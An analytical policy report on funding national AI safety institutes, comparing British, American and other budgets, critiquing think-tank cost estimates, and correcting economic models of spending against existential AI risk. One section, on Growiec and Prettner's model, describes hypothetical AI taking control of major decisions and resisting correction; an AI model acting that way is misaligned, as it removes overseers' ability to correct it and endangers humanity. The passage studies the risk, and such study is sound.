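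In an action plan published in July 2026, a month before the enforcement powers took effect, the Commission acknowledged that most third-party evaluation of advanced models happens outside the EU. It announced an EU evaluation capacity that must cover cybersecurity, and a secure platform for testing. It also promised research support through Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, two of the EU's main funding programmes. The Paris Peace Forum says the Commission had not decided whether this money would support independent research or only regulatory testing and practical deployment.

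National governments in Europe have mostly built on existing agencies. France launched its institute, INESIA, in January 2025 by bringing together its cybersecurity authority and bodies that specialise in AI and measurement. The institute's 2026 roadmap covers offensive cyber capabilities and methods for certifying the security of AI systems. In June 2026 Germany's National Security Council approved an AI security institute based on the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency. The German institute has not funded outside research so far, although the research ministry opened a call for projects on AI and IT security in 2024.

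This approach costs little at first because the host agencies already have buildings, staff with security clearances and legal departments. It also makes the cost hard for outsiders to see. A government can announce an institute without providing much new money, and an engineer on loan from a cybersecurity agency may not appear in the institute's budget.

Italy's 2025 AI law earmarks up to €1 billion for AI and cybersecurity, more than ten times AISI's annual budget. But the money goes to companies as venture capital, not to open research, and the national cybersecurity agency's role is regulatory. Counting the money as security research would put Italy far ahead of Britain, even though Italy has no comparable research programme.

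### Canada and Japan

Canada has the clearest funding for outside researchers after Britain. Its AI safety institute, launched in 2024, has a research programme of about C$27 million. Canada's research council and signals intelligence agency also jointly fund projects on robust and secure AI, each worth several million Canadian dollars over several years. The intelligence agency pays for unclassified work that researchers can publish. The US centre has no equivalent. The Paris Peace Forum notes that American university research on AI and cybersecurity depends mainly on the National Science Foundation, whose budget is under pressure.

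Japan's AI safety institute tests AI systems, but it has no grant budget and commissions no outside research. The government's AI strategy of December 2025, revised in June 2026, widened the institute's remit to include evaluating advanced models and protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks. The institute runs evaluations and mock attacks, and in January 2026 it opened these exercises to Japanese security companies. Working with companies spreads skills quickly but does little to answer research questions that have no commercial demand yet.

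Singapore, South Korea and India also have AI safety institutes. In May 2026, Singapore hosted more than 100 researchers from 13 countries, who agreed on shared research priorities and moved cyber misuse to the top of the risks they put to policymakers. Such agreements cost little and can stop several governments from paying for the same test. But they don't fund the research, and the Paris Peace Forum finds that most G7 countries rely on evidence that others produce and pay for.

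The Forum concludes that the main problem is how funders divide the money, not how much there is. It bases this on a consultation with researchers and funders in ten countries, who described grant rounds too slow for the field and reviewers who understood only half of a proposal. One American philanthropy said that it takes five months at best to get from a call for proposals to payment. These are real obstacles, but the Forum is also recruiting funders for a joint programme to fix them. Its survey of governments suggests that the amount matters too, since the American, German and Japanese institutes have no grants to divide.

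### The main bodies compared

The table compares the British and American centres with five others. A dash means that the table gives no budget figure for that body.

| Body | Public money | Main duties | Funding for outside research |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | Planned: £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year to 2029/30. Announced: £120 million more | Tests models and studies protections | More than £15 million in grants |
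| US: CAISI | Appropriated: up to $10 million for 2026. Requested: $27 million for 2027 | Tests models and supports standards | None |
| Canada: AI safety institute | About C$27 million for a research programme, period not stated | Supports AI safety research | Yes, and a research council and an intelligence agency fund more |
| EU: AI Office | – | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Planned through EU programmes |
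| France: INESIA | – | Evaluates models and develops certification methods | Not specified as of July 2026 |
| Germany: AI security institute | – | Will evaluate models and work on cybersecurity | None so far |
| Japan: AI safety institute | – | Evaluates models and runs mock attacks | None |

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the £120 million increase to $161 million in October 2026. At that rate, AISI's 2025/26 budget was about $89 million, and the £60 million planned for each later year is about $80 million. Even without the increase, AISI would have roughly eight times the US centre's appropriation and three times the administration's request for 2027.

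### Would matching Britain cost $850 million?

IFP says the US centre would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same fraction of its government budget on it as Britain spends on its own centre. IFP does not state next to the claim which budget totals it used, and the choice of totals makes a large difference to the result.

In 2025, British public spending was about £1.35 trillion and US federal spending was about $7 trillion. AISI's £66 million was therefore about 0.005% of British public spending. The same share of US federal spending would be about $340 million.

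That comparison is slightly unfair to Britain, because the British total includes local government while the US federal total excludes states and cities. Using American spending at all levels, which was roughly $11 trillion, raises the figure to about $540 million.

A second method counts only departmental budgets, the part of spending that ministers allocate in a spending review. These came to about £650 billion in Britain and exclude most pensions, benefits and debt interest. The closest American equivalent is discretionary spending, the roughly $1.85 trillion that Congress appropriates each year. On this basis, the United States would need to spend about $190 million to match Britain. The table also shows the results for AISI's planned £60 million, and for the £100 million a year it would get if ministers spread the October increase over three years.

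| British total | American total | Match for £66 million | Match for £60 million | Match for £100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All public spending | All federal spending | $340 million | $310 million | $520 million |
| All public spending | Federal, state and local spending | $540 million | $490 million | $810 million |
| Departmental budgets | Discretionary spending | $190 million | $170 million | $280 million |
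| Departmental budgets | All federal spending | $710 million | $650 million | $1,080 million |

For £66 million, the last row comes closest to IFP's figure, but it is not a fair comparison because it mixes two kinds of total. Scaling £66 million up to $850 million for a $7 trillion federal budget implies a British total of about £540 billion, which is much closer to departmental budgets than to all public spending. IFP may therefore have left pensions and debt interest out of the British total but kept them in the American one. If so, counting the same kinds of spending in both countries would cut its figure to about $540 million using all public spending, or about $190 million using departmental budgets.

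Both consistent methods have flaws. Total spending includes commitments such as state pensions, which are a poor guide to how a government ranks AI against its other priorities. Departmental budgets are a better guide, but the British ones include the National Health Service, while most US federal health spending falls outside the discretionary total. Removing health from both sides would make the comparison fairer and would probably raise the answer above $190 million.

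IFP's broader point still holds after the correction. The US centre gets $10 million, so Britain devotes about 34 times as large a share of total spending to its institute as the US does, or 19 times as large a share of departmental budgets.

The gap disappears if each body's funding is compared with its parent organisation's budget. AISI's £66 million was about 0.4% of the £15.7 billion in departmental budgets that DSIT sought for 2025/26. The US centre's $10 million is about 0.5% of NIST's $1.847 billion for 2026. But this mostly reflects the size of the parent organisations, since DSIT funds most of Britain's public research and NIST is one agency among many.

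A share of the budget is a poor guide to what a centre needs. A thorough test of Kimi K3 takes about as many engineers and computers in Washington as in London, regardless of the size of each government's budget. The United States does have reasons to spend more than Britain, including that it has more infrastructure to protect and is home to most of the leading developers. But the increase should be based on the extra tests and staff needed, rather than on how much larger the federal budget is. In dollars, IFP's own estimate of $84 million for a fully equipped US centre is almost the same as AISI's budget before the October increase.

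## What would a well-equipped national centre cost?

Going by three proposals that American policy groups published in 2025 and 2026, a well-equipped US centre would cost between $59 million and $155 million a year to run. One of the three also includes $155 million to $275 million in start-up spending, probably mostly for computers that a hostile state could not break into. All three came out before AI researchers' own use of AI became expensive. Paying for that could add tens of millions of dollars a year.

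IFP explains most fully how it reached its estimate of $84 million. That figure is close to AISI's budget, but the similarity is weaker support than it looks because IFP compared its staffing with AISI's while making the estimate.

### From a list of tasks to $84 million

An analyst can build a budget from tasks by listing the jobs the government has given a centre, estimating how many people each job takes, multiplying by the yearly cost per person, and adding the cost of whatever the centre must buy. Critics can then dispute each part separately, which they can't do with a budget copied from another country. But the number of people each job takes is still a judgement, and the rest of the budget depends on it.

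IFP took its list from the AI Action Plan and from the commerce secretary's 2025 instructions to the centre. To estimate staff costs, IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the standard federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits, facilities and administration. This gives about $350,000 per employee. The multiplier comes from NIST's 2025 budget, in which internal running costs were 1.78 times salaries.

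The tasks fall into four workstreams that together cost $52.0 million. Dividing each workstream's cost by the all-in cost per staff member gives almost exactly a whole number of people, so the workstreams seem to include only staff. The table reconstructs the rest of the sum.

| Item | Cost | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
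| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership and support staff (inferred from the total) | $12.7 million | 36 |
| Other overhead, 10% of staff costs | $6.5 million | – |
| Contracts and grants, 10% of staff costs plus overhead | $7.1 million | – |
| Compute, 8% of staff costs plus overhead | $5.7 million | – |
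| Total | $84.0 million | 184 |

The support staff are the only part of IFP's estimate that does not quite match its $84 million total. IFP says it assumed one support employee for every six to ten technical staff. For 148 technical staff, that means 15 to 25 support staff and a total of only $74 million to $79 million. Reaching $84 million would take about 36 support staff. IFP may have applied the ratio separately to different teams. One leader or briefer for every ten people, plus one operations employee for every six, would bring the total to about $85 million. The gap is small, and it may be why the appendix gives the cost as "up to" $84 million. The summary at the top of the same document gives it as "at least" $84 million.

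With all the percentages included, each extra employee adds about $456,000 to the budget, so an error in the headcount would change the total far more than an error in the compute percentage. IFP calls its headcount conservative because testing for hidden backdoors and for resistance to attack is an unsolved research problem that could need many more people. It also expects the Energy and Homeland Security departments to help develop the biological, chemical and nuclear tests, so they would pay part of the true cost.

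Other assumptions may make the estimate too high. The multiplier of 1.8 already covers administration, so the further 10% for overhead may count some costs twice. Without that 10%, the total would be $76 million. IFP also uses one salary for everybody, which it acknowledges is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. It is also unclear whether the centre could hire those researchers at federal salaries.

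The model also assumes that the engineers who build the first tests will take on new tasks later. But if tests keep going out of date, many of the 70 people who develop evaluations will be busy building replacements.

### What the $26 million version leaves out

IFP also priced a "limited" centre at $26 million a year, which is close to the $27 million the administration requested for 2027. If the same percentages apply, that pays for about 57 people, including support staff.

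The limited centre would still run its core tests on new American and foreign models, which cover cyberattacks, backdoors, Chinese government propaganda, and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It would do basic research on how other countries use AI, meet outside groups twice a year, and keep a small team on international standards.

It would drop joint research with DARPA and the hackathons meant to bring in new ideas and talent. It could not help industry add AI incidents to its standards, or help companies protect AI secrets from theft. It would have little influence over what the intelligence agencies collect on foreign AI projects. It would do very little for a planned clearing house where banks, utilities and other infrastructure companies would warn each other of AI-enabled attacks.

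A centre with 57 people would mostly lose outreach and coordination, which other agencies could partly take over. The bigger loss for security is that it would run fewer tests, less often. The first $26 million is therefore the best value in the cost model, but a poor guide to what the centre needs when several important AI models come out in the same month.

### A hundred people for $59 million

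The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, arrived at a lower figure six months earlier. An appendix to its report *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) prices a centre of exactly 100 people at $59.2 million a year:

- 35 specialists, of whom ten work on cyber threats, ten on biology, ten on Chinese Communist Party influence in models and five on other foreign threats;
- 20 general evaluators and AI scientists;
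- 10 information security staff;
- 10 people to deal with companies, other agencies and foreign governments;
- 25 leaders, lawyers, operations staff and others.

These people cost $34.2 million. The remaining $25 million consists of $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for compute.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* puts the all-in cost per employee at $342,000, nearly the same as IFP's figure but calculated differently. It starts from a salary of $190,000, then adds 30% for benefits, based on labour statistics, and 50% for overhead. The two budgets differ mainly in how much they buy from outside. Contracts, grants, events and travel take a third of the *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* budget, while contracts and grants take less than a tenth of IFP's. Buying in work suits a centre that finds it hard to hire, but the centre still needs enough experts of its own to judge what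 the contractors deliver.

NIST's plans for 2027 imply a lower cost per employee than either model. The agency expects to pay $5.1 million in salaries and benefits for 25 full-time equivalents, or $204,000 each. IFP's salary plus 30% for benefits comes to $254,000. If NIST could fill every post at $204,000 and other costs fell in proportion, the $84 million centre would cost about $67 million. That is doubtful, because NIST's lower figure probably reflects more junior staff.

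### The proposal for an enlarged centre

The 2025 FAS memo proposes a centre called "CAISI+" with a much broader job. As well as testing models, it would fund research on alignment and control and warn the president directly of AI emergencies. Its director would by law be the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the power to call emergency meetings of the National Security Council. The memo puts the running cost at $67 million to $155 million a year, with 80 to 150 technical staff.

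| Estimate | Running cost per year | Staff | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, limited | $26 million | About 57 | $456,000 |
| IFP, equipped | $84 million | About 184 | $456,000 |
| *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* | $59.2 million | 100 | $592,000 |
| FAS, CAISI+ | $67–155 million | 80–150 technical | $840,000–$1.03 million per technical employee |
| AISI, 2025/26 budget | $89 million | More than 100 technical | At most $890,000 per technical employee |

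The last two rows divide the whole budget by the technical staff alone, which makes CAISI+ look twice as expensive per person as IFP's centre. The FAS memo allocates 40–60% of all posts to technical research. If its 80 to 150 technical staff fill those posts and make up half of the workforce, the centre would employ 160 to 300 people. At IFP's cost per person, that would come to $73 million to $137 million, well inside the memo's range. The two proposals may therefore assume a similar cost per person and differ mainly in how many people they think the centre needs.

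The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes another design, a federally funded research and development centre. An outside organisation runs this kind of laboratory for one government sponsor, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. A prototype with dozens of staff might cost "a few tens of millions" of dollars a year. The memo gives no estimate for the full version but compares it to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

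That comes to $186,000 per person, less than half of IFP's figure. It is an odd benchmark, because the main argument for such a laboratory is that it can pay more than the civil service. The memo is more useful on computing. Training an industry-scale model from scratch can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but the memo estimates that a laboratory testing finished models would need only millions of dollars of compute a year. One drawback is that recent laboratories of this kind took about 18 months to set up.

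### Why secure computers dominate the start-up cost

CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, which is more than its first year of operation on both the low and high estimates. Very little of this is for computer chips. The FAS memo cites an estimate that testing would need 128 to 512 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Meta used 16,000 to train one of its Llama models. Assuming $50,000 per GPU, including its share of servers and networking, the cluster would cost $6 million to $26 million, less than a tenth of the set-up budget.

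The expense comes from protecting the cluster. Besides model weights, it would hold secrets used in the tests, such as details of nuclear weapons design. The FAS memo therefore recommends Security Level 5, the highest on a scale published by RAND, a research institute. A system at that level can withstand attacks by the most capable states.

According to Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, such a state might bribe or blackmail an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery, pick up faint signals from computers, exploit software flaws that nobody else knows about, or send armed people into the building. Stopping only some of these attacks is of limited use, because the attacker can choose another. The centre therefore needs a shielded and guarded building, vetted staff, hardware with a traceable history, software that experts have checked line by line, and regular mock attacks by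 people as skilled as the real attackers. Most of these measures cost about the same for 100 GPUs as for 500.

Nevo, who helped to define the security levels, says that no existing facility can make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against such an attack. Any price for one is therefore a guess, including the memo's, because a builder would have to do research before ordering some of the parts. Nevo recommends a feasibility study, then small pilot sites that can run models but not train them, and only then full-scale data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. A testing centre needs something like the pilot. An ordinary Energy Department supercomputing facility costs $400 million to $600 million to build, according to the FAS memo, so the memo's estimate is plausible for a small site, but the research could easily push the cost higher.

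The centre might not need its own site. The FAS memo suggests that it borrow the Energy Department's classified computers at first, and later run only the most sensitive tests in the secure core. FAS also wants the centre to use Energy and Defense Department facilities for top-secret work that the Commerce Department cannot originate. Because the June 2026 order gave classified cyber testing to other agencies, one shared site makes more sense than two. The Defense or Energy Department would run Nevo's pilots for several government users, and the pilots could also take in a model that turned out to be dangerous after training.

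A centre that tested only downloadable models could do without the secure site, because those models' weights are already public. A centre without one could still test closed models through the developer's own computers, but it would depend on the developer's cooperation and could not safely use its most secret test questions. The FAS memo warns that a centre unable to hold weights securely would be severely limited in what it could evaluate.

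The memo proposes starting procurement in the first six months and construction after a year, which is a reason to start early, at least on design. A feasibility study would cost little compared with the building, and Congress could pay for one before deciding which agency should own the site.

### Who made the estimates

All of these groups want a larger government effort, and none would have to run it. Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis wrote the $84 million estimate, according to the Institute for Progress' *IFP Update* (2026). Their think tank uses it to lobby for a bigger appropriation, asking Congress for "at least $84 million per year" in *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, which also proposes that the centre advise senior officials and AI companies directly. Weinbaum and Tellis checked their staffing estimates with members of leading evaluation organisations, who know the work best but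 also tend to think it deserves more money.

The FAS memo is the work of one fellow in a six-month, part-time programme that helps people promote policy ideas. This is limited support for a $275 million building, though the memo's wide ranges do reflect the uncertainty. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* argues for broad preparation for AI emergencies, with the centre supplying the technical knowledge. Its staffing figures are round numbers, such as ten people, and look more like an illustration than the result of a staffing study.

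The arithmetic is mostly sound, and the sponsors' interests don't make the figures wrong. However, nobody with a reason to keep costs down has published a rival estimate for the same tasks.

### What AI use adds to the bill

Researchers at AI companies now hand much of their work to AI agents, which use a great deal of computing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) valued the median researcher's use of agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day. That figure is based on list prices, the rates that outside customers pay, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026).

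At $2,400 a day, 250 working days come to $600,000 a year. IFP's model includes about $31,000 of compute per employee, a twentieth of that amount, and the all-in cost of an employee is about $350,000. On these figures, a centre that used AI as OpenAI does would spend more on AI for its researchers than on employing them.

IFP's allowance was reasonable when the research for it began. In late March 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $14 of AI a day, according to the investor Tunguz. By mid-August the figure was above $600 (Fortune, 2026). *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) finds that the value of this use has recently doubled about once a month.

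The next table starts with the $84 million centre and adds the cost of AI use by the 109 people who would develop and run its evaluations. The original compute allowance for the tests themselves is unchanged.

| AI use per person per day | Per person per year | For 109 people | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 (OpenAI median, late March 2026) | $3,500 | $0.4 million | $84 million |
| $600 (mid-August 2026) | $150,000 | $16 million | $100 million |
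| $2,400 (October 2026) | $600,000 | $65 million | $149 million |

If all 184 employees used AI at the October rate, the total would reach $194 million. If the same proportion of the limited centre's staff used agents, its cost would rise from $26 million to about $46 million. In Britain, $600,000 each for 100 technical staff would come to $60 million, three-quarters of the roughly $80 million that AISI was due to receive this year before the October increase.

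### Would a public centre need that much?

A national centre would probably not need to use as much AI per researcher as OpenAI does. OpenAI's staff build new models, which involves far more coding and experimentation than testing a finished one. The company also supplies its own AI, so its researchers have little reason to economise, and list prices overstate what their use costs the company. A government would have to pay the list price or negotiate a discount, possibly with a company whose models it tests.

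Older models may be good enough for routine work. The price of a given level of AI performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI. A centre could use a cheap model to sort through test records and save expensive ones for hard problems. But OpenAI's bill rose even as prices fell, because its researchers kept finding more for agents to do. By October, the average researcher's agents were running for a combined total of about 45 hours a day, according to The Rundown AI.

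In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, reported by The Rundown AI, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. A government team that made that trade at IFP's staff costs would save about $234,000 a year for each remaining person, or $940 per working day. If the agents cost more than that, the team would be better off hiring people. OpenAI can justify spending more because its researchers cost much more than civil servants. The $940 figure is only a rough ceiling, because the question was hypothetical and the respondents work for the company that makes the agents. A centre that can't fill its vacancies might reasonably spend more.

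OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, although the mix of tasks also changed. Researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". A testing centre especially needs someone to check its agents' work, because an agent that misreads a test record could hide a dangerous result.

The $2,400 figure could also be too low, because a budget has to cover average use, and the median understates the average when a few people use far more than the rest. Tunguz puts the top tenth of researchers above $7,000 a day in August, when the median was about $600. Those figures imply an average of at least $940, more than 50% above the median. If use at a public centre were as uneven, a budget based on its typical employee would run out early.

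For a centre that does everything on IFP's list, $100 million to $150 million a year therefore looks more realistic than $84 million, excluding any secure site. The lower end seems more likely, since it already allows each evaluator $600 of AI use a day. But any estimate of AI use will probably be wrong before long. A fiscal 2027 budget based on the March figure of $14 a day would have been too low by a factor of about 170 in the first month. Extrapolating the recent trend is no better, because eleven more months of doubling would bring the median researcher's AI use to nearly $5 million a day.

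Congress and the British Treasury could give AI use a budget line separate from salaries and let the centre's director move money between the two. The director could then hire more staff when AI agents perform worse than expected, and buy more computing when they improve, without waiting a year or more for the next budget.

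## How much would be worth spending to reduce the risk?

The budgets so far add up the cost of a centre's tasks. Economists can also start from the harm, by estimating what people would pay to avoid it and how much of it the money would prevent. The Stanford economist Charles Jones built a model that does this. With its units corrected and its other assumptions unchanged, the model justifies spending nothing if the risk of human extinction is 1%, and 15.8% of GDP (a country's yearly output), or almost $5 trillion a year for the United States, if the risk is 10%. Jones's draft, which mixes up its units, gives 15.8% as the best level of spending.

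### What a 1% risk is worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value that US agencies put on a life when they write safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is more than 5% of GDP a year. The calculation counts only people alive today.

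Jones compares this with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by cutting economic activity, when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount, but the comparison shows that a rich country will accept large losses to avoid a risk smaller than the one many AI researchers describe.

The $100,000 is an upper limit, because it is what people would pay to remove the whole risk. A programme that removes a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth as much. Jones therefore needs a model of how much safety spending reduces the risk.

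### The condition for the best level of spending

Imagine a person with income *y* who spends *x* on safety and consumes the rest, *c*. The chance of extinction is δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. If humanity survives, the person enjoys a future worth *V*, which a factor β discounts because it comes later. The person chooses *x* to make this total as large as possible:

u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

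The first term is the enjoyment the person gets from consumption now, and the second is the chance of surviving times the value of the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs as much in lost enjoyment as it gains in survival:

u′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*

Here u′(*c*) is the enjoyment from one more dollar of consumption, and −δ′(*x*) is how far one more dollar of safety spending reduces the risk. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by u′(*c*)*c* gives Jones's condition, in which *s* is the share of income that goes to safety:

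*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*

The left side is safety spending divided by consumption. On the right, η is the elasticity of risk to spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk is δ, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by yearly consumption. The best share to spend on safety therefore rises with the risk, the value of life and how much extra spending reduces the risk.

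Jones first tries numbers that he considers low. He assumes that the risk is 1% and that 1% more spending cuts it by 0.01% of its current level, so η is 0.01. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. The best level of spending is then 0.01 × 1% × 180, or about 1.8% of GDP.

### Jones's fuller model

In the fuller model, the effect of spending depends on how much people have already spent. Half of the 1% risk is fixed however much people spend, and the other half shrinks as spending rises. Spending a year's GDP would halve the removable part, and each further year's GDP would halve what was left. Society has ten years before it learns whether the catastrophe happens.

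On these assumptions, Jones calculates that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for the ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable, instead of 50% | 5.9% |
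| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Catastrophe comes after 5 years instead of 10 | 16.9% |
| Catastrophe comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Because he is unsure of the inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. It was zero in 33.1% of them, which happens when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. With the other baseline values unchanged, the best level falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% or if the money is five times less effective.

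### A mismatch of units

The 15.8% result fails a simple check. At $85,000 of GDP per person, spending 15.8% of it a year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. In return, the risk falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. By Jones's own valuation, nobody should accept that deal.

The model treats the ten years as one period and measures spending as a share of ten years' income. But it sets the value of remaining life at 180 times one year's consumption, when it should be 18 times ten years' consumption. This overstates the value of life tenfold relative to the money spent to protect it. The quick estimate has the same problem. It is right for one year of spending, but if the spending must continue for ten years, the best level is 0.18% of GDP a year, or about $56 billion a year in the United States.

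The condition multiplies the risk by the value of life, so if the value of life is a tenth as large, the risk must be ten times as large to give the same answer. The table compares the results of the draft's method with those using consistent units, keeping the other baseline assumptions.

| Risk of extinction within ten years | Best spending, draft's method | Best spending, consistent units |
|---|---|---|
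| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | Zero |
| 2% | 23.2% | Zero |
| 5% | About 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | About 40% | 15.8% |

With consistent units, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The best amount to spend would also fall to zero in most of the simulated cases, because Jones capped the risk at 2% in his main run.

The case for large spending still holds after this correction, but it now depends on a higher risk or on caring about future generations. Jones chose 1% to be cautious. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. At those levels, optimal spending in the corrected model is still 8% to 16% of GDP. If one future generation counts, as in the last row of Jones's table, a 1% risk justifies spending about 5% of GDP a year, even with consistent units.

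The baseline no longer supports the claim that a 1% risk is enough by itself. Jones made that claim to Stanford GSB (2026), his university's business school, saying that people would take "economically large" actions even at 1%. The abstract of Jones's 2025 book chapter also keeps the draft's conclusion that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year.

### Which inputs are measured?

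| Input | Baseline | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a life | $10 million | Standard figure in US safety rules |
| Yearly consumption per person | $56,000 | Measured |
| Risk of extinction | 1% | Opinion, set below the survey medians |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | Guess |
| Share of that part that a year's GDP would remove | 50% | Guess |
| Time until the catastrophe | 10 years | Guess |
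| Weight on future generations | None | Moral choice |

Only the first two rows rest on data, and even the value of a life is less certain here than usual. Agencies use it for small risks, such as a slightly more dangerous road. Applying it to a risk so large that people would have to pay much of their income to reduce it assumes that they would keep paying at the same rate.

The two guesses about what money can do matter as much as the size of the risk, but much less evidence supports them. Researchers have at least answered surveys about the risk, whereas Jones has no data on how much of it a given sum would remove, so he lets that share range from 0% to 99% in his simulations. He is being honest about the uncertainty, but an average over such a wide range mostly reflects the range he chose.

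### Would society pay to avoid an AI takeover?

Jones assumes that companies will build powerful AI and asks how much to spend on making it safe. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity and must weigh faster economic growth against the chance that AI takes over and destroys humanity. They ask first how much risk the planner would accept, and then how much the planner would pay to remove it.

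They split the risk into four steps. Let *p*₁ be the chance that AI able to do all human work arrives, *p*₂ the chance that it then takes control of major decisions, *p*₃ the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare, and *p*₄ the chance that an AI with good goals later goes wrong and resists correction. The probability of doom is then:

*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the total is 19%. If the first is 20% and the others are 10%, the total is 0.38%, the same as the estimate Growiec and Prettner report for "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. Growiec and Prettner chose these inputs as illustrations, and no one has surveyed experts on the separate steps. If the catastrophe happened within ten years, optimal spending in the corrected version of Jones's model would be more than a fifth of GDP with the 50% inputs and nothing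 with the lower ones.

The last step, *p*₄, is the main difference from Jones, who treats the danger as a single event. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the danger can build up unnoticed or appear years after the AI takes control. If the risk cannot fall to zero, their planner may prefer not to build such AI at all. That result reverses only if life can keep getting better without limit as people grow richer, because the gains from growth can then outweigh even extinction. Even then, the planner would pay a lot to reduce the risk.

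Growiec and Prettner conclude that there is "an alarming underinvestment" in AI safety research. The sum their planner would pay to bring the risk to zero shows that success would be very valuable, but not that more research would succeed, and a finance ministry needs to know both. Their model also leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, so it is of little use for assessing the cyber and biological threats that take up most of the British and American centres' testing. They point out that including accidents and misuse would raise the total harm.

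### The 37% rule from information security

Companies face a smaller version of this problem when they decide how much to spend on protecting their computers. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, published a model in which a firm should spend at most about 37% of the loss it expects to suffer without protection, and often much less.

The expected loss, *E*, is the chance of a breach times the damage it would do. A 10% chance of losing $1 billion gives an expected loss of $100 million. In one version of the model, spending *z* on protection leaves an expected loss of *E* × e^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how well protection works and e is about 2.718. The firm wants to keep the sum of the remaining loss and the spending as low as possible:

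*E* × e^(−*kz*) + *z*

The total is lowest when one more dollar of protection prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. This happens at *z* = ln(*kE*)/*k*, or a share of the expected loss equal to ln(*kE*)/(*kE*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The share peaks at 1/e, about 37%, when *kE* equals e. Protection that works badly (*kE* of 1 or less) is not worth buying. When it works very well, a little is enough, and with a *kE* of 100 the firm should spend less than 5% of its expected loss.

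In Jones's table, the best level of spending also falls when spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%. Spending also reduces the removable risk exponentially in his model, so the rule provides a second check on his baseline. He values the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP, and 37% of that is 22% of a year's GDP, or 2.2% a year for ten years. No assumption about effectiveness could justify spending more than that on a 1% risk of which half is removable. The draft's 15.8% is seven times this limit.

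The 37% limit depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI. The model covers one firm's single decision about a loss of known size. The firm cares only about the average outcome, so it treats a small chance of ruin like a routine expense of equal expected cost. The limit also requires protection to improve smoothly as spending rises, but Nevo describes security against hostile states as something closer to a threshold. If attacks are stopped only once all the necessary protection is in place, and all of them are stopped then, the right amount to spend could be almost the whole expected loss.

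*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies the model to controlling AI agents' actions, which is also a decision for the organisation that runs the system. A government would get a different answer because it counts losses that the firm ignores. Suppose the expected loss from thieves copying an AI model is $100 million for its developer and $900 million for everyone else, because criminals would use the copy. The developer should spend at most $37 million to reduce its own loss, but the limit for society, which bears both losses, is $368 million. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, because once bankrupt it can't pay for the damage it has caused.

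That gap is a reason for public money or regulation, though it doesn't show which is better. Jones thinks companies' decisions are almost certainly inefficient because of the gap, and raises the idea of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

### Break-even without a catastrophe

Jones's model is of little use to anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is tiny. Break-even analysis avoids this problem by starting with a programme's cost and calculating how much harm the programme would have to prevent to pay for itself. Readers can then judge whether that much is plausible.

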